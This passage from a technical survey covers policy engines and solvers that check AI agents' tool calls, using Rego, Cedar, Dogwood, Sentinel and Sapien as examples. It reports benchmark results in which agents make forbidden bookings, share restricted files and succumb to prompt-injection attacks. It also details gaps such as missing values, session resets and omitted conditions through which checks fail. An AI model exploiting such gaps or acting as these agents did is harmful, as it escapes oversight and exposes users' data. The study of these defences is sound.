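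The remaining 29% and the 2.6% that Yu and colleagues report for Gemma measure different things. Yu and colleagues counted changes that broke a rule, while Winston and colleagues compared changes with those the task called for. A booking on the wrong flight can be invalid without breaking any rule. Conditions that were too loose, or values that GPT-4o misread, could also have let invalid changes through. Winston and colleagues do not separate these causes, so the result does not show how well Z3 would work with correct facts.

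### The same policy in rules, code and a model

Ravindran and Deochake compared three evaluators in ToolGuardian: a logic-based engine using Answer Set Programming, in which a solver derives conclusions from facts and rules; a hand-written Python program with risk scores and thresholds; and the model gpt-oss-120b. They did not test the model with a check behind it, but their results can be used to work out what a check would have added. With the complete policy, none of the evaluators made a mistake on the 20 scenarios, so a veto would not have changed the results.

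Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the model made four false denials and one false approval. A veto by the logic rules would have corrected only the false approval, raising the score from 15 to 16 out of 20, while an override would have raised it to 20.

A separate test asked which tools an agent should have access to in the first place. It used 16 tools, half of them harmful versions of real ones. A harmful document converter, for example, also sent the document's contents to an outside server. The harmful versions kept the original descriptions. Ravindran and Deochake gave the evaluators more evidence in four steps, and their scores imply the following numbers of rejected tools:

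| Evidence, each row adding to the last | Logic rules: harmful / harmless | Python code: harmful / harmless | Model: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Calls to the operating system | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Behaviour in a trial run | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Source code | 7 / 2 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 2 |

When the evaluators had only the tools' descriptions, a veto by the logic rules would have blocked five harmful tools and five harmless ones. Once they knew which operating-system calls each tool made, the same veto would have stopped at least three harmful tools that the model had admitted, without blocking any harmless ones. The model had given those three or more tools a warning or a restriction, whereas the rules rejected them outright. The Arkansas gates corrected the same kind of leniency.

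After the trial runs, the model and the rules rejected equal numbers of tools, so a veto could have caught at most two more harmful ones. The last step also exposed powerful functions in harmless tools. The model and the logic rules both rejected a legitimate terminal-control program because its source code could run commands and capture the screen. A veto would not have corrected this mistake, since the rules made it too.

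Yu and colleagues compared compiled rules with a reviewing model on live airline conversations. Before each proposed change, the reviewing model read the whole conversation and checked the change against a checklist. The agent completed 32.0% of tasks in all five runs under the compiled rules and 38.0% under the reviewing model. With 50 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. When a locally run model was the reviewer, the figure fell to 16.0%, clearly worse than under the rules. Changing the reviewing model can therefore remove the benefit of the check, a risk the compiled rules avoid because they do not depend on a model once they are in use.

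### Rules and tests from the same policy

These experiments show how a check affects an agent on tasks the check's designers could see, but not how many requests a new set of rules would cover in an untested service. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on tasks built around that policy. They repeated the experiment with new runs of the same 50 tasks, and they say a cleaner test would finalise the gates before using new tasks.

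The choice of tasks can change the result. On eight airline tasks chosen because they often led to forbidden changes, the gates raised success by 30.0 points instead of 12.4. In a real service, the gain would depend on how often customers ask for things the rules forbid and how often the agent complies. Reddy and colleagues looked for another benchmark with suitable rules, permissive tools and requests that invite violations, but found none. The closest, a set of office tasks called WorkBench, rarely led the agent to break a rule.

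Other researchers used the benchmark itself to adjust their rules. Winston and colleagues ran it to find conditions that were too loose, then tightened them. Zhang and colleagues compared their rules with the reference solutions and changed two, one of which had blocked cancellations that the reference solutions include. These are sensible ways to debug rules, but they mean the results partly reflect how well the rules fit these tasks.

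Separately written rules can share a mistake. When Yu and colleagues replayed the airline conversations, their handwritten rules blocked all 228 actions that the compiled rules had refused. Yet the policy lets a customer with a basic economy ticket upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights, and both sets of rules forbid it. The researchers found the error only when they had another model review a sample of refusals against the full policy, then checked the ones it flagged against the records.

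A missing rule was easier to find when only one rule set lacked it. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two requirements for which the compiler had produced no rule. The handwritten rules had originally missed both too. Yu and colleagues added rules for them after an audit of individual calls, and the measured violation rate with the check in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

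## Tests in which the engine lacks facts or receives wrong ones

The gates in the airline experiments took fares, booking dates and insurance from the benchmark's database, which was correct by design. In real use, a policy engine may receive an outdated role, a misread amount, the wrong recipient or an invented purpose. It can then apply a correct rule and still return a wrong decision.

### One refund, two sources for the date

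Suppose Dana asks for the refund on the 41-day-old order by typing "Jonas bought a headset twelve days ago and it came broken, please refund him 180 euros". A model turns the sentence into a query with `"order_age_days": 12`. Every condition holds, so OPA returns `{"result": true}`. If the system also requests a verdict from the model, the model will probably approve too, because it relies on the same sentence. The shop then pays a refund that its policy forbids.

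The mistake is not visible in the log. The log contains the query, the policy version and the answer, and an auditor who replays the query gets the same answer. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the 12 with the order database, which the engine could have used itself.

The safer approach, as before, is to take only the order number and the amount from the model. OPA can then work out the age from a table of orders that the shop has loaded:

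```rego
order_age_days := (time.now_ns() - data.orders[input.resource.id].bought_at_ns) / 86400000000000
```

The divisor is the number of nanoseconds in a day. The result is 41 whatever Dana writes, and OPA denies the refund.

The database can also be wrong, for example if a clerk entered the date of a replacement shipment as the purchase date. But Dana can't change that date by rewording her request, and correcting the record also corrects every later decision. The model can still pick the wrong order, and the database doesn't record which one Dana meant.

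### Which facts may feed a rule

Facts differ in who can make them false, and this determines how a rule may use them.

| Source | In the refund example | What a rule may use it for | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | Dana's login | Any condition on who is asking | Someone else uses her session |
| System records | Dana's role, the order's date and customer | Any condition | Outdated copies, data-entry mistakes |
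| The user's statement | "Refund him 180 euros", "it came broken" | What the user wants, but not whether they are entitled to it | Mistakes and lies |
| The model's reading | Which order Dana means, whether her complaint is plausible | Choosing a record for the engine to check, or adding a reason to refuse | Misreading, manipulation |

Dana's statement is the right source for the amount she wants. The engine compares that amount with the limit, and the application pays exactly what the engine checked. But if the shop had an exception for faulty goods, "It came broken" would be Dana's own evidence that she qualifies for it, so the rule should require a record, such as an inspection of the returned headset.

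A model's reading is safest in a condition that can only make a rule stricter. If an attacker fools the model, the result is then no worse than if the condition didn't exist, although a mistaken reading can still cause false denials. The Arkansas gates also only deny requests, but they rely on the model's own findings, so a misreading can disable the protection.

Purpose is the hardest fact to obtain, because few systems record why someone wants something. The shop could require that the customer has filed a complaint, so that its records would show part of the purpose. But a record is only as reliable as the people who can write to it, and a friend of Dana's could file a false complaint.

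### What Rego does with a missing value

Facts may also be missing, and default deny doesn't cover every such case. The outcome depends on how the condition is written and on whether the field is absent or set to `null`, the JSON marker for an empty value. The table assumes that all other conditions for the refund hold.

| Condition | Value missing | Value is `null` |
|---|---|---|
| `order_age_days < 30` in a rule that allows | Denied | Allowed |
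| `order_age_days >= 30` in a rule that forbids | Allowed | Allowed |
| `not data.refunded[input.resource.id]` in a rule that allows | Allowed | Denied |

A comparison with a missing value never holds, as in the earlier example with a set of violations. This is unsafe in a rule that forbids something, because the rule doesn't apply when the value is missing. But `null` is a value, and Rego ranks it below every number, so `null < 30` holds. An order with its age field set to `null` can therefore pass as a recent one.

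The last condition is meant to prevent a second refund on the same order. In Rego, `not` holds if the expression after it is false or undefined. If the table of refunded orders fails to load, every order looks unrefunded.

The policy's author can prevent these errors by requiring each fact explicitly. Adding `is_number(order_age_days)` rules out a missing or empty age. The condition `data.refunded[input.resource.id] == false` holds only if a record shows that the shop has not yet refunded the order.

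### Errors in turning a request into engine input

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how often models misread requests. It had models turn help-desk messages, such as "I need to do experiments with the robot arm", into structured changes to a network's access policy. The models had to identify the person or program, the service, the devices allowed to connect and whether to permit or deny access, along with any expiry date or time of day. This task closely resembles filling in Dana's query, although the result is a lasting policy change rather than a single decision.

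Five network experts invented 50 scenarios. Each scenario appeared in nine wordings, making 450 requests. An answer counted as correct only if it fully matched the expected one. The table shows six of the 17 models, tested with the records of a small network.

| Model | All requests | Everything stated, including ID numbers | Indirect references, such as "our gitlab server" | Request only implied |
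|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 95.8% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 9.3% |
| Falcon3 10B | 24.2% | 52.7% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-4.1 made 14 mistakes in 450 requests. It is an old model by late 2026, but it had generated the invented university's records, which may have helped it. The benchmark contains no malicious or unsolvable requests, so it doesn't measure whether a model asks for clarification when it should.

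Some models did worse on larger networks. Llama 3.3 70B scored below 20% when it received the records of a network at least about eight times as large, but above 80% when a search first selected the records most similar to the request. The best score for any model with this search was 98.7%.

Wessner and colleagues also ran two wordings of one request 100 times each, choosing a scenario in which at least one model failed systematically. The direct wording asked for Vincent Parks to have access from his PC to the server for code deployment. GPT-4.1 was right 99 times and Qwen3.5 122B was right 20 times. In 73 runs, Qwen chose a different server. The indirect wording said that a lab technician had written programs on his PC and wanted to deploy them. Qwen was right 78 times and GPT-4.1 was right 38 times. In 60 runs, GPT-4.1 left out the restriction to the technician's PC.

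A policy engine might catch the wrong server if its rules don't let Parks use that server. The missing restriction is harder to catch because the result is a valid request for broader access than anyone wanted. An engine would reject that request only if a rule required every such request to name a device. In the system Wessner and colleagues propose, the people responsible for the affected services must approve each change.

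### Violations that depend on hidden facts

The engine can lack a fact it needs even when the model translates a request perfectly. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains an employee handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. But the sheet is a staffing plan with guidance on pay that HR had put in the folder temporarily, and only HR and management may see it.

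The user made an honest request, and nothing in the folder listing indicated a restriction. An engine that only checked whether the user may share files would have allowed the action too. To deny it, the engine would need data on who may see the sheet and what David's role is.

Wu and Gong published a benchmark of such cases, PhantomPolicy, in April 2026. It has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones, set in an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The agents could search contacts, read and share files, and send email, but the results contained no policy labels. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini. They reviewed all 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels, because an agent's actions did not always match the design of the case.

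| What the agent does | Fact hidden from the agent | Violations in risky cases, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Sends content from an internal discussion to an outsider | The discussion was internal | 36 of 40 |
| Emails confidential figures that the user typed in | The figures are confidential | 39 of 40 |
| Shares a folder that includes a restricted file | The file's permitted audience | 39 of 40 |
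| Sends a document to someone who may not see it | The document's permitted audience | 39 of 40 |
| Sends an outsider a summary of several documents | One of the documents is confidential | 34 of 35 |
| Sends a confidential document to the outside party it concerns | The document is confidential | 29 of 30 |
| Deletes or forwards an important email thread | The thread's importance | 36 of 40 |
| Contacts someone who has left or whose contract has ended | The person's status | 34 of 35 |

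Each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky cases and in 2 to 8 of its 60 safe ones. The high rate is weak evidence about the models' reasoning, because the deciding facts were deliberately hidden. The instructions also discouraged caution by telling the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, violations in risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122. The prompt still didn't identify which files were restricted or which contacts had left, so the models presumably guessed from names and context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 15 violations in 60 cases, but GPT-5.4 nano still had 51.

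### Checking the text or checking the records

Wu and Gong then applied two fixed checks to the recorded runs. The content-only check searched the visible text for patterns such as sums of money and words like "salary" or "pricing". The other check, Sentinel, read the company's records of people, documents, projects and groups.

| | Content-only check | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 122 of 304 | 267 of 304 |
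| Lawful runs blocked | 5 of 296 | 5 of 295 |
| Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |

The two checks blocked the same number of lawful runs, so Sentinel's advantage comes from the violations it blocked. The content-only check was deliberately simple, and commercial products that also read document labels would probably do better.

Sentinel handles the onboarding folder in five steps:

1. **Translate.** It turns the agent's call into three proposed links, one from each file to David Liu.
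2. **Fork.** It makes a temporary copy of its records.
3. **Mutate.** It adds the three links to the copy, leaving the real records unchanged.
4. **Check.** It tests seven fixed rules on the copy. The rule on information flow fails, because the staffing sheet is for HR and management and David is an engineer.
5. **Decide.** It acts on the most serious result. A broken hard rule blocks the action and a broken soft rule leads to a request for clarification. If no rule is broken, the action goes ahead.

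All of this takes less than a millisecond and involves no language model.

#### The violations Sentinel missed

Sentinel missed 37 violations, 24 of them in risky cases. Most of these 24 involved important email threads or information the agent had read earlier in the session. In ten of the 24, Sentinel asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong count as a miss because the user could still approve the action. Some of these misses result from the design, since the rule against deleting important threads can only trigger a request for clarification.

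The other 13 missed violations were in cases meant to be safe, where the model did something wrong that the researchers had not anticipated. Sentinel blocked five of the 18 violations in the safe cases, compared with 262 of 286 in the risky ones. Eighteen is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the 93.0% depends heavily on the researchers having written both the rules and the cases.

Sentinel can also miss confidential figures that the user types in, because it looks for exact dollar amounts and percentages. An email with rounded figures might get through. Sentinel doesn't check the agent's text replies to the user.

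#### Incomplete records

PhantomPolicy gives Sentinel complete records, which few companies have. Wu and Gong therefore ran a separate simulation. Sentinel caught every violation when its records were complete, and they then removed people and documents from those records at random.

| Records kept | Violations caught, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
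| 0% | 20.0% |

The last 20% needed only information about where the session had started. Removing the outside contact with the most connections lowered the catch rate by 23.3%, but eight of the 26 important entries could each be removed individually without changing it. Sentinel caught only 40% without the labels that separate internal from external people and documents.

Sentinel may allow an action when a record is missing, because its published algorithm responds only to rules that it finds broken. In principle, Sentinel asks for clarification when it lacks a fact, which would be safer than an OPA rule that treats a missing value as harmless. But Wu and Gong list asking for clarification about absent records, instead of allowing the action, as a question for future work.

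### Steps that are allowed one at a time

An engine can detect some violations only by checking several actions together. In one PhantomPolicy case, the agent reads an overview written for partners and then a confidential financial report, and emails a summary of both to a partner. The agent is permitted to read both documents and to email the partner, so checking each action separately would allow all three.

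Sentinel catches this by keeping a list of every document the agent has read in the session. When the agent sends an email, Sentinel treats information from all of those documents as flowing to the recipient. This is cautious enough that it would also block an unrelated message to the partner after the agent had read the report. Wu and Gong acknowledge that longer sessions would need a more detailed record of which information came from which document.

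OPA can apply similar rules if the application supplies the history as data. A stateful engine keeps the history itself and updates it after every action.

#### Rules written for a single task

Sapien, a stateful engine that researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented in October 2026, uses a new policy for each task. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, before the agent reads any emails or web pages that might contain an attacker's instructions. For Dana's request, the policy might be:

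```text
find_orders(customer="jonas")@found .
refund(order_id=PREDICATE(is_headset_order), amount=PREDICATE(is_price_paid))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@found` stores the result of the search. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed refund with the stored result. The amount must therefore match the order database, whatever the agent writes.

Sapien turns this expression into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted actions. At first, the automaton permits only the search. Once the search returns, it permits one refund, whose order and amount must match the result. Sapien blocks a refund before the search, a refund of a different amount or a second refund, and returns the failed condition to the agent. If an action could fit the policy in more than one way, Sapien tracks each possibility until a later action rules some out.

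Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compared the engine with a simple list of permitted tools for each task. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and counted an attack as blocked only if the policy left no way to carry it out.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 949 attacks, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
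| Toolathlon: 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, so a list of allowed tools often can't prevent them. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text, usually the wording of a message or the contents of a file. Sapien can ask a language model a narrow question about such text, for example whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The researchers assumed that the attacker could fool that model every time, but the fixed conditions still applied.

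The added safety only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. Some wrongful refusals came from missing facts, because the model that writes the policy doesn't see the data. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". Agents often could not recover from a refusal, and 11 of the 20 AgentDojo tasks with a refusal failed.

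Writing a policy for every task is also slow. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien to check whether the agent does what the user asked, not whether the user is allowed to ask for it. If Dana requested a refund on her own order, Sapien would write a policy that permits it, so the shop would still need its ordinary refund rules to decide whether she is entitled to one.

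#### Rules over a session's history

Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in 2026, lets an organisation write lasting rules about sequences of actions. It extends Cedar, so existing Cedar policies still work. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine in AgentCore records each request, successful result and error in a session, so a rule can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action occurs or cap a running total.

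AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has already looked up. The shop could use the same pattern to check the customer on a refund:

```text
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_order"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
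        output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
        output.customer: context.input.customer
    }
};
```

This rule permits the refund only if a lookup in the past hour returned the same order and customer. If the agent invents a customer or confuses two people called Jonas, the values don't match and the engine denies the refund. The rule checks the model's reading against a system record, but the agent could still look up the wrong order and then refund it.

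Timing can make a history incomplete. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars are requested at once under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests denies the third.

The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. An agent can reset a limit by starting a new session, so AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller. A Dogwood rule in AgentCore so could not enforce the earlier example's shop-wide cap of ten refunds a day. The shop would have to keep its own count and supply it to the engine as a system record. If the engine has any such rules, a request with no session ID fails, so an agent cannot avoid them by leaving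 the ID out.

These rules are also harder to verify. Cedar comes with tools that can prove properties of a set of policies, but according to InfoQ, they don't work on Dogwood's conditions about past events. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives exact comparison of policies and a path to temporal rules as reasons NVIDIA chose Cedar for its agent sandbox. With Dogwood, a team can't yet have both for the same rule. Another approach is to search an organisation's rules, before an agent runs, for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. AWS's Greenlight service, in preview in December 2026, does this, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*.

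## Tests of whether the written rules match the intended policy

A policy engine checks a model against the written rules, so it can't correct a mistake in those rules. It repeats the mistake on every request that the faulty rule affects. For example, if a refund rule lacks its age limit, the engine allows refunds on all orders that are too old, whereas a model that wrongly allows 5% of forbidden refunds allows only some of them.

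The risk grows when a model writes the rules, because the same misreading of the policy can then affect both the rule and the verdict. Suppose the shop allows refunds "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from purchase. One model writes a rule that counts from delivery, and a second model reads the policy the same way when it judges requests. The engine and the second model then both approve a refund for an order bought 34 days ago and delivered 28 days ago. The engine's error rate on such requests is 100% in the veto formula, so the veto blocks none of them.

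An engine will accept a rule that is well formed but wrong. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), GPT-4 wrote valid AWS policies from 47 loose descriptions, but most of them allowed some requests that the reference policy denied and denied some that it allowed. GPT-4 is long outdated, but newer models still make such errors. LACE could still make them despite its perfect score for rule generation, because that score only measures whether each rule matches the sentence a homeowner typed.

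### A refund rule that passes its tests

Suppose a model writes the shop's refund rule and leaves out the ban on refunding one's own order:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action.name == "refund"
    data.roles[input.subject.id] == "support"
    input.action.amount <= 200
    input.context.order_age_days < 30
}
```

OPA loads this without complaint. The shop then runs four unit tests, each of which pairs a request with the expected answer:

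| Request | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana refunds Jonas 180 euros on day 12 | Allow | Pass |
| Dana refunds Jonas 250 euros on day 12 | Deny | Pass |
| Dana refunds Jonas 180 euros on day 41 | Deny | Pass |
| Lee from the warehouse refunds Jonas 180 euros on day 12 | Deny | Pass |

The tests exercise every line of the rule, so a coverage tool would report 100%. Coverage can't reveal a missing condition, because it counts only the lines that exist. Dana can now refund her own purchases, and only a test like this one would show it:

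```rego
test_worker_cannot_refund_own_order if {
    not allow with input as {
        "subject":  {"id": "dana"},
        "action":   {"name": "refund", "amount": 180},
        "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "7802", "customer": "dana"},
        "context":  {"order_age_days": 12}
    } with data.roles as {"dana": "support"}
}
```

To write it, someone has to remember the ban. A model that generates tests from the finished rule sees nothing that would suggest it.

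Restoring the missing condition, `input.resource.customer != input.subject.id`, makes this test pass but may not stop Dana. Many shops give an employee one ID as a member of staff and another as a customer. If Dana works as "dana" and shops as customer 50718, the two values always differ, so the condition always holds and her own refunds still go through. The test passes only because its author made up data with "dana" in both fields, and it would fail with Dana's real records.

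### Conditions that disappear in translation

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, counted some of the conditions that models leave out. They compared two ways of turning 372 access requirements from an existing collection into Rego. In direct generation, Claude received each requirement with a short prompt. In the structured version, Claude first split the requirement into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The system then checked these parts against a list of permitted names, had Claude write the rule, and returned any errors for correction.

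| | Direct generation | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for which it attempted a rule | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Rules that passed all automated checks, as a share of 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| The same, for the 77 requirements that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibitions with an active deny rule | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions present | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status conditions present | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

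The structured version produced about 130 more passing rules than direct generation. Only 13 of these came from the 77 requirements that both methods attempted, so nine tenths of the gain came from requirements for which direct generation wrote no rule. The last three rows are more directly relevant to false approvals, but they cover only 22 conditions.

A written rule that omits a condition can permit more than the intended policy does. Without an ownership condition, a rule meant to let patients read their own records can let them read anyone's. Without a status condition, a rule meant to let staff cancel pending orders can let them cancel orders that have already shipped.

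The effect of a missing deny rule depends on the surrounding rules. For a sentence such as "warehouse staff may not issue refunds", direct generation often produced only `default allow := false`. On its own, this default refuses the refund. But if another rule lets all employees issue refunds of up to 20 euros, warehouse staff can issue them too, because there is no deny rule to prevent it.

The 50.3% is the share of rules that compiled, met style checks and passed tests of requests they should allow and requests they should deny. The system adjusted each "allow" test until its input satisfied every condition in the rule, and each "deny" test until its input broke one. A rule could therefore pass without matching the intended policy. The faulty refund rule would pass, as would a rule with an extra condition that nobody wanted. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure falls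 short of equivalence with the original intent, and they plan to separate the writing of tests from the writing of rules.

The perfect scores for ownership and status are also partly due to the system's design. The system searched the original sentence for phrases such as "their own records" or "pending" and sent the rule back if the matching condition was absent. This check is useful for patterns someone has anticipated, but it could send back a correct rule for the refund policy, where "their own orders" calls for the opposite comparison.

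### Tests written by a different model

In *Reparo*, published in October 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst separated the two tasks. They collected 228 GitHub repositories that use OpenFGA, Cedar or Rego. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a new policy for each repository from its code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' policy. If a policy failed the language's official validator, the model received the error message and tried again.

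GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 then worked out the expected decisions from the same material. Each test case contained a request, the data needed to evaluate it, the expected decision and the lines of evidence behind that decision. For example, one repository holds a bookstore application. Under its documentation, publishers may view their own books, and its code records each book's publisher in an `owner` field. The model built a test in which a publisher called William asks to view a book he owns, with "allow" as the expected decision. The policy engine evaluated every request against the new policy.

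| Language | Valid after repair | Agreement with expected decisions | Test cases that depend on six or more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | Under 3% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% |

Nearly every policy was valid, yet about one in five Rego decisions differed from the expected result. The researchers attribute the gap between Rego and OpenFGA to the number of conditions. In OpenFGA, 81.9% of test cases depended on at most one condition, such as whether a user belongs to a team. A decision that combines a role, an amount, a date and several other facts gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model translated each condition correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all the conditions right in a six-condition decision only 83% of the time.

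That can't be the whole explanation, because Cedar and Rego had almost the same share of cases with six or more conditions. Rego had fewer very simple cases, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Rego also has no equivalent of Cedar's schema, a file that lists the types, attributes and actions a policy may use. The models received this file when they wrote Cedar.

Faulty tests caused some of the disagreements. Two people reviewed 390 test cases and found 96.9% of the OpenFGA cases, 93.1% of the Cedar cases and 91.5% of the Rego cases correct. Even if every faulty Rego test had caused a disagreement, they would explain fewer than half of the Rego disagreements. The tests also left much of each policy untested. For Rego, a single model's tests ran only 60% to 68% of the lines.

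#### What agreement can hide

Using different models to write the policy and the tests reduces the risk that both contain the same model's characteristic errors. But both models still read the same documents, so the researchers warn that their errors may coincide. The procedure also rechecked only the test cases that disagreed with the policy. In the bookstore application, one test expected a user to be refused access to someone else's book, but the policy allowed it. Rechecking the code revealed a comment granting that exception, so the researchers' system corrected the test. If the policy and the test had both left out the exception, they would have agreed and the case would not have been rechecked.

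For Rego and OpenFGA, the test-writing model also received the names of the inputs that the new policy uses, so that its requests would run. The tests therefore could not cover behaviour that depends on any other input. The faulty refund rule never mentions the order's customer, so tests limited to that rule's inputs could not describe a worker refunding her own order. In Cedar, the input names come from the schema, so tests can use a `customer` attribute listed there even if the policy ignores it.

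In one case study, it is hard to tell whether the generated policies corrected the developers' policy or introduced a mistake. The developers' policy for a photo-sharing application let one named user view an album of public photos, while the generated policies let any logged-in user view it. The generated policies matched every expected decision from both test-writing models, and the researchers describe the change as a sensible generalisation. Given the album's name, they may well be right, but only the application's owner can say whether the original restriction was deliberate.

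The developers' policies were no better as a standard. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of them, depending on the language, failed their own validator, though some of these failures were minor, such as a missing configuration file. The application's code is also a doubtful standard. The models were instructed to follow the code wherever it contradicted the documentation, so if the shop's existing software had always let workers refund their own orders, the generated policy would preserve that fault.

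### Searching every request with a solver

Unit tests try one request at a time, while a solver can search all possible requests at once. To compare two policies, the solver looks for a request that the first allows and the second denies, and then for the reverse. If it finds no such request in either direction, the policies are equivalent.

This works only if someone can translate the policies exactly into formulas. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed for this purpose. Cedar has no general loops, its rules have no side effects, and its schema fixes what each attribute can contain. When the solver reports that two Cedar policies are equivalent, they are, and when it reports a difference, it can produce a request for which they give different results. Comparisons took 75 milliseconds on average across three example applications. A finding of equivalence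 holds for one schema only. In one of the examples, a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original until someone adds an action beneath an existing one.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) gives an example of an error that ordinary tests could easily miss. A photo application lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits the rule into three parts for readability, one of which forbids access to private photos. Because a forbid rule overrides every permit in Cedar, owners can no longer see their own private photos. The solver reports that the new version is less permissive.

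A solver can also find faults within a single policy. AWS runs such checks on Cedar rules that a model has written from plain English, according to its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026). The checks detect a refund rule that no customer can satisfy because it requires membership of the gold and platinum tiers at once. They also detect a discount rule that covers every order because it applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Checks on the whole set of rules detect a permission that a prohibition always overrides.

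The faulty refund rule has none of these defects. It allows some requests, denies others and contradicts nothing, so it would pass these checks if written in Cedar. If an earlier version had included the ban, comparing the two would expose the fault. The solver would report that the new version allows more requests, and could give a refund by Dana on her own order as an example. Without an earlier version, someone could state the ban as a separate requirement and check whether any permitted refund breaks it. Anyone who remembers to do that could also have put the ban in the rule, but the separate requirement would still catch later edits that allow banned refunds.

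#### What is harder in Rego

Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, write that no authorisation language before Cedar had an exact translation of this kind. They argue that expressive languages tend to be harder to analyse, and Rego is more expressive than Cedar. A Rego rule can search through nested data, count matching entries or fetch a fact over the network while it runs. A solver would need a formula for each of these operations, and the result of a network request isn't available until the rule runs.

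Teams that use Rego can write unit tests or have a second person write them, review the rules, and log cases where a model's decision differs from the policy engine's. They can also run the old and new versions of the rules on the same recorded requests and compare the decisions. This catches many unintended changes, but it doesn't test requests that nobody has made yet.

Cedar's restrictions also limit what a policy can calculate. A Cedar policy can't count Dana's refunds for the day from a table and refuse the eleventh, as a Rego policy can, so the refund application has to supply the total. The solver then verifies the rule about the total but not the code that calculates it.

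### Approving a plan before the policy exists

To check a policy, a solver needs a second policy or a stated requirement to compare it with. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a paradox in supplying one. If an administrator can write a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it into a policy without a language model. But if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's reading against.

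The reply in Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, is to use a model to bring the ambiguities to light and have a reviewer settle them before anyone writes the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another model. AutoCedar works in five steps:

1. It splits the requirements document into sentences and proposes a schema for the reviewer to approve.
2. It maps each sentence to the requests it affects. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permissions is complete, it asks the reviewer.
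3. It turns each condition into a small piece of Cedar, which the reviewer sees in plain English beside the original sentence.
4. It combines the approved pieces into a plan. The plan's "floors" are requests that the policy must allow, and its "ceilings" are limits that the policy may not exceed.
5. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the plan. After a failure, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually receives an example request.

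A finished policy satisfies:

```text
floors ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceilings
```

In the running example, a musician shares an album with her band and its producer, and nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deliberately removed the embargo rule from the policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The model would then receive an instruction to tighten the policy.

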